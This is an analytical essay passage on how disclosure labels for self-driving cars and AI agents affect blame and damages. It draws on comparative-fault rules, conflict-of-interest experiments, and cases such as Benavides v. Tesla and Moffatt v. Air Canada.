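Tracing the person responsible for harm is of limited use if they can't pay for it. Many countries therefore require drivers to have insurance as well as a license plate. The article quoted by Marginal Revolution draws on the rules for aircraft, ships, drones and road vehicles, and proposes requiring agents to have financial backing and allowing authorities to suspend them. For a company with thousands of agents, insurance would be a routine expense. For someone like MJ Rathbun's operator, who ran an agent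 as an experiment, it could cost more than the experiment was worth. A sensible rule might therefore require insurance only for agents that can spend money or publish without a person's approval.

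## Where blame falls after a disclosure

A "self-driving" label on a car could reduce what an injured pedestrian receives even when it doesn't defeat her claim, because a jury might decide that the label should have made her more careful. Labels might also make companies less careful, or lead the public to blame pedestrians for a car's mistakes.

### What a 20% share of the fault costs

Suppose a labelled taxi brakes too late and hits a pedestrian, and her losses come to $1,000,000. The jury blames the company for the late braking, but puts 20% of the fault on her because it thinks the label should have made her wait. How much she receives depends on her state's rule:

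- Pure comparative fault, which California uses, reduces her compensation by her share of the fault, however large it is.
- A 51% bar, which Texas uses, does the same but gives her nothing if she was more than half to blame.
- Contributory negligence, which Virginia and a few other states still use, normally gives her nothing if her own carelessness helped to cause the accident.

| Rule | Not at fault | 20% at fault | 35% at fault | 55% at fault |
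|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $650,000 | $450,000 |
| 51% bar | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $650,000 | $0 |
| Contributory negligence | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The label therefore costs her $200,000 in California or Texas, and her entire recovery in Virginia. It can cost more in Texas if she made another mistake. Suppose she was also looking at her phone, and the jury would assign her 35% of the fault without the label but 55% with it. The extra 20 points still cost her $200,000 in California, but in Texas they cost her $650,000 because they raise her share of the fault above 50%.

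Robertson's *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (2024) describes further differences between states. Some refuse compensation to anyone who was as much to blame as the defendant, or whose fault was more than slight. In some states, including Nebraska, an injured person's negligence doesn't reduce her compensation if she sues under strict liability for a defective product, but in Iowa and Washington it does. So the same label could have no effect on a pedestrian's compensation in one state and eliminate it in another.

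The jury's 20% is hard to justify. If she stepped out without looking, she was careless whether or not the taxi had a label. If she looked and reasonably thought it would stop, the label gave her no reason to think otherwise. Nearly all the pedestrians researchers filmed at Stanford crossed in front of a labelled car in the usual way, and it would be odd to call her careless for doing the same. A company that used the label to pay less would be shifting blame onto her unfairly, because she could not have learned from it that the taxi would brake late.

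A status disclosure can sometimes fairly increase a pedestrian's share of the blame. If he knows that a turquoise lamp means the car is driving itself, but steps out because the woman at the wheel smiled, he has ignored a good reason not to rely on her. He may be partly at fault, though the car still had to detect and avoid him.

### Could a label entitle people to expect more care?

The pedestrian's lawyer could argue that the label counts against the company instead:

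1. The label tells people that a machine is driving.
2. Companies promote these machines as safer than human drivers, partly because software doesn't get tired, drunk or distracted.
3. A pedestrian who knows this can reasonably expect the taxi to notice her and stop.

Therefore, she was not careless to rely on it, and the company should have to drive as well as it led her to expect.

Some people do seem to think this way. The Dutch drivers in Soni and colleagues' experiment accepted smaller gaps in front of a car when they thought it was driving itself. But the argument is a stronger reason to excuse the pedestrian than to raise the company's duty. If a label raised the standard of care, a company could lower the standard by removing the label, without making pedestrians any safer. English law doesn't lower the standard of care for learners who display an L-plate, and it would be just as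 strange to lower it for a taxi company whose cars carry no label.

The argument has limits even as an excuse, because no car can stop instantly for someone who steps out right in front of it. The label alone is therefore weak evidence for either side, and the jury would do better to consider how the taxi drove and how the pedestrian crossed.

A disclosure that reduces what a company owes for an injury may also weaken its incentive to prevent the injury. Suppose a better sensor would cost $900,000 and prevent one $1,000,000 injury. A company that has to pay for the whole injury saves money by buying the sensor. If a label reduces its bill to $800,000, it saves money by leaving the sensor out, although the injury still costs $1,000,000 in total. Robertson cites a similar worry that companies have too little reason to write software that anticipates human mistakes if they can blame careless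 people.

Robertson also reports the opposite worry, that companies will bear too much of the cost if they can never point to someone else's carelessness, and that this will delay technology that could save lives. That is a good reason to let a jury consider that a pedestrian was on her phone, but not to let it consider a label that gave her nothing useful to do, since pedestrians already have a strong incentive to avoid being hit by cars.

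### Advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest

A disclosure could also change how the discloser behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this with advisers who had a conflict of interest, meaning they could gain by giving bad advice. Cain's dissertation describes the experiment in detail.

The researchers asked 147 students to play either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each. Estimators read a suggestion, saw the jar from about three feet away for ten seconds, and made their own guess, earning more if it was accurate. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. Estimators in one group got a note in large type about this conflict of interest.

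The jars contained $18.16 on average.

| Average | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers inflated their suggestions by another $4 when the estimators knew about the conflict. Estimators allowed for only part of this, and their guesses varied more. The average guess in the disclosed group was almost exactly right, but only because high and low guesses cancelled out. Individual estimators made larger errors and earned less, while their advisers earned more, though the differences in pay fell just short of statistical significance.

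The jars were an imperfect test because people tended to undervalue them. Inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice, so an estimator who sensibly discounted it could end up further off. The researchers therefore had 261 people estimate the sale prices of houses, a task they were better at. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when the conflict was disclosed.

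Advisers may exaggerate after a disclosure for two reasons. An adviser may expect the other person to discount what she says. She may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. In a follow-up study, people judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first. Not every adviser exaggerated, however, and a smaller group became more restrained.

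### When disclosure improves behaviour

The advisers in these experiments could not get rid of their conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested what happens when advisers can. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, while the people they advised saw only a small corner of it. When advisers had no choice about the conflict, 67% of those who had to disclose it gave biased advice, compared with 33% of those who didn't have to.

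The researchers then let other advisers choose between being paid for accuracy and being paid for overestimates. When the conflict of interest would stay hidden, 63% chose to be paid for overestimates. Only 33% did so when they would have to disclose it. Disclosure now helped the people who received the advice, 35% of whom got the answer right, compared with 14% without disclosure. Most advisers who turned the conflict down gave an ethical reason.

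Other researchers have found that disclosure can work even when a conflict of interest is unavoidable, and Cain and Banker (2020) discuss three examples in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* In experiments by Koch and Schmidt, disclosure reduced bias when advisers could gain a reputation and the people they advised learned the right answers. Church and Kuang found that it helped when people could punish bad advisers, and Sah found that it helped when advisers worked under a medical norm of putting patients first.

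Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to identify. A doctor with ties to a drug company may sincerely believe in the drug, and a patient who gets worse can't easily tell whether the doctor's advice was biased. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but Church and Kuang accept that their punishments were more reliable than real ones would be. Both sides could be right, since disclosure may restrain people who expect to be caught and embolden those who don't.

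### Would AI companies react the same way?

None of these experiments involved a company that runs AI agents. The disclosures in them also revealed a motive, whereas a "self-driving" label on a taxi doesn't reveal any reason for its owner to be careless. At least four things would have to be true for such a label to make a taxi company less careful.

For the taxi's label to have the same effect as the disclosure in the coin experiment, the people who decide how the taxi drives would have to see it as a warning that makes pedestrians responsible for themselves. The advisers in the experiment knew what the estimators had read, but in a large company, the engineers who set the braking distance may never think about the label.

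They would also have to gain from taking less care, which is plausible. A taxi that waits less at crossings can complete more trips, and an agent that holds five tables gives its customer more choice.

A company that felt freer to cause harm after disclosing its agent would still need to expect to get away with it. A taxi company can't easily hide a collision, and it has to worry about lawsuits and regulators. The company behind a booking agent has less to fear, because each restaurant sees only one cancelled table. This kind of moral licensing is therefore more likely to be a problem with small, scattered harms than with crashes.

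Finally, the company would have to be unable or unwilling to get rid of what it discloses. A driverless taxi company can't give up driverless taxis, but a company whose shopping agent takes commissions from sellers can stop taking them. If it had to tell every shopper that the agent had picked a $450 item over an identical one at $425 because of a commission, it might well stop. So disclosing a specific practice that a company could change is more likely to improve its conduct than disclosing that it uses AI.

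Disclosing a commission could still backfire if the company keeps it. In an experiment described by Loewenstein and colleagues, advisers recommended the worse of two prize draws because they would benefit. Without disclosure, 52% of people followed this bad advice. When the adviser disclosed the conflict, 81% did, although they trusted the advice less. They felt uncomfortable refusing to help the adviser or seeming to accuse the adviser of dishonesty. People may feel less of this pressure from software, which is another reason for an agent to say that it is an AI.

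Regulators could look for moral licensing by comparing how closely a company's taxis pass pedestrians before and after it adds labels. They can also avoid encouraging it by not letting labels reduce what companies pay for injuries. Otherwise, engineers would have a financial reason to treat labels as a substitute for care. Utah's safe harbour doesn't create this incentive, because it protects businesses only from penalties for failing to disclose.

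### Blaming the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over the system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When a person absorbs the blame, this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

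In a 2016 video, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat of a partly automated car was "only there for legal reasons", but after a crash, carmakers usually argue that the driver was responsible for watching the road. Robertson points out that jurors easily recognise mistakes such as speeding or playing with a phone. They may therefore blame the driver heavily even when there is little evidence that he could have prevented the crash.

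Early investigations of crashes involving automated driving often focused on human error first. After a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry in Florida in 2016, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown, the highway patrol blamed the lorry driver. Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* says NHTSA then concluded that Brown was also at fault, because he would have seen the lorry if he had been looking. Only a later investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board closely examined how the technology had contributed.

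When a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian, she may be the nearest human. She has even less control over the taxi than a driver who can press the brake. A label identifying the taxi as driverless could make it easier to blame her, because people may think she should have noticed it.

However, experiments suggest that people can be harder on machines than on humans. In one that Robertson describes, people thought the victim of a crash should receive more money if automation had caused it than if a human driver had. In another, sitting judges put more fault on an autonomous vehicle than on a human driver and awarded higher damages. The judges may have been biased against the technology, or they may have thought a manufacturer was better able to prevent the accident.

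These experiments compared automated driving with human driving, so lawyers and regulators still have to guess how people divide blame between an automated car and a pedestrian, and whether a label changes the division. A simple study could test both by showing mock jurors the same collision with and without a label on the car and asking what percentage of the fault belongs to each side.

### Jaywalkers old and new

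Before cars became common, people could walk in the street much as they liked. The historian Peter Norton has described how American carmakers and motoring groups helped change this in the 1920s. According to Issues in Science and Technology, cities reorganised their streets around cars, and children learned the new rules at school. People who walked where they no longer belonged were called "jaywalkers". A driver who hit one could now say the victim should not have been there.

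In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona as she pushed her bicycle across a road outside a crossing. Later that year, Bloomberg reported that some supporters of self-driving cars, including people who worked on them, wanted pedestrians to adapt again. They wanted people to behave more predictably, because software could recognise them more easily at marked crossings. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher whose fund had invested in driverless start-ups, said, "Please be lawful and please be considerate."

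*Self-Driving Car Makers Prepare to Blame “Jaywalkers”*, an article from Streetsblog USA, which campaigns for safer streets, presents this as an attempt to shift blame. Uber's software had struggled to identify Herzberg, and the backup driver had been watching a television show. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, while the backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. This outcome is close to what Elish's theory predicts.

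Ng's advice was not unreasonable, since using a marked crossing can be safer with human drivers too. It becomes a problem when companies or courts turn advice that makes up for a weakness in the software into a duty. Pedestrians would then have to change where they walk so that companies could put unfinished cars on the road, and would be blamed if they didn't.

If a city teaches everyone that a pulsing light on a car means the car is stopping, a company may argue that anyone who crosses without that signal is jaywalking, even if the car was slowing down.

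### Does a label make other drivers responsible?

Some opponents of labels in Britain raise the same worry about self-driving cars, arguing that a label could imply that other drivers, not the manufacturer, are responsible for what happens around the car. HERE lists this argument in its post about Driverless Futures, the University College London project behind the surveys by Tennant and colleagues. The post does not name anyone who made the argument or give evidence that people interpret labels this way.

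The argument is still worth taking seriously, because signs often change what is expected of the people who read them. Drivers who see an L-plate are supposed to be patient, and those who see "Baby on board" may feel they should keep their distance. If one of them then hits the car in front, people may think that driver should have known better.

But as *Nettleship v. Weston* shows, asking one driver to take extra care doesn't excuse another's carelessness. The argument is therefore a good reason to tell the public what a label does and doesn't mean, and a weaker reason to leave labels off, especially when most people in Britain want them.

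### Tesla, Air Canada and California

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the best evidence on how juries divide blame for a crash involving an automated car. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and was looking for it when the car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

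In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that Tesla had to pay more than $42 million in compensation for its share, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the victims. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

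The verdict partly supports both theories about blame. The jury put most of the fault on the human, as a moral crumple zone would predict, though McGee had been reckless. But it also held Tesla partly responsible, even though the driver was supposed to be watching the road. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads and monitored their attention better. They also criticised the name "Autopilot" for exaggerating what the system could do, so a company's description of its technology can count against it.

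None of the fault went to Benavides Leon or Angulo. If McGee had been the injured person suing, he would have recovered nothing in most states because he had 67% of the fault. Under pure comparative fault, he would have received a third of his compensation.

Tesla has appealed, and its supporters rely partly on disclosure. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other business groups, argues that Tesla gave "extensive warnings" about Autopilot's limits and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla should not face punitive damages when the jury mostly blamed the driver. Whatever the appeals court decides about McGee, warnings to him could not have helped two people standing beside a parked car.

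In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada tried to blame its own chatbot. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral, and the chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada then refused the discount because its rules required him to apply before he flew. It argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy.

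A tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including fees. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, explains that a company can be liable for its chatbot's careless misstatements. The argument about the link matters most here because it resembles the claim that a person warned about an AI should have checked what it told her. The tribunal thought Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another. Its decision doesn't bind other courts, and Moffatt was a customer rather than a third party, but a restaurant that believes an AI agent's booking could also argue that it had no reason to check.

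California has since ruled out the first of Air Canada's arguments by statute. Since January 1, 2026, the law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, notes that no defendant had succeeded with this defence, so the law prevents a future problem more than it fixes an existing one.

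The law does not stop a company from blaming the injured person. Business groups worried that the bill would exclude evidence about other people's fault, and legislators amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences remained. The final text expressly allows evidence about "the comparative fault of any other person or entity" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026). A taxi company in San Francisco can't argue that its car acted on its own, but it can still argue that a pedestrian who saw the label should have waited.

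No court is known to have reduced an injured person's damages because an AI was labelled. This may be only because the question has rarely come up. The law firm Baker McKenzie observed in mid-2026 that few American decisions explicitly mention AI agents. A label could also affect a case without any public record of it, because companies often settle in private and a jury that puts 20% of the fault on a pedestrian usually doesn't have to explain why. To keep jurors from reducing damages merely because an AI was labelled, judges could tell them to count a disclosure against the injured person only if it gave her a reason, and enough time, to act differently.
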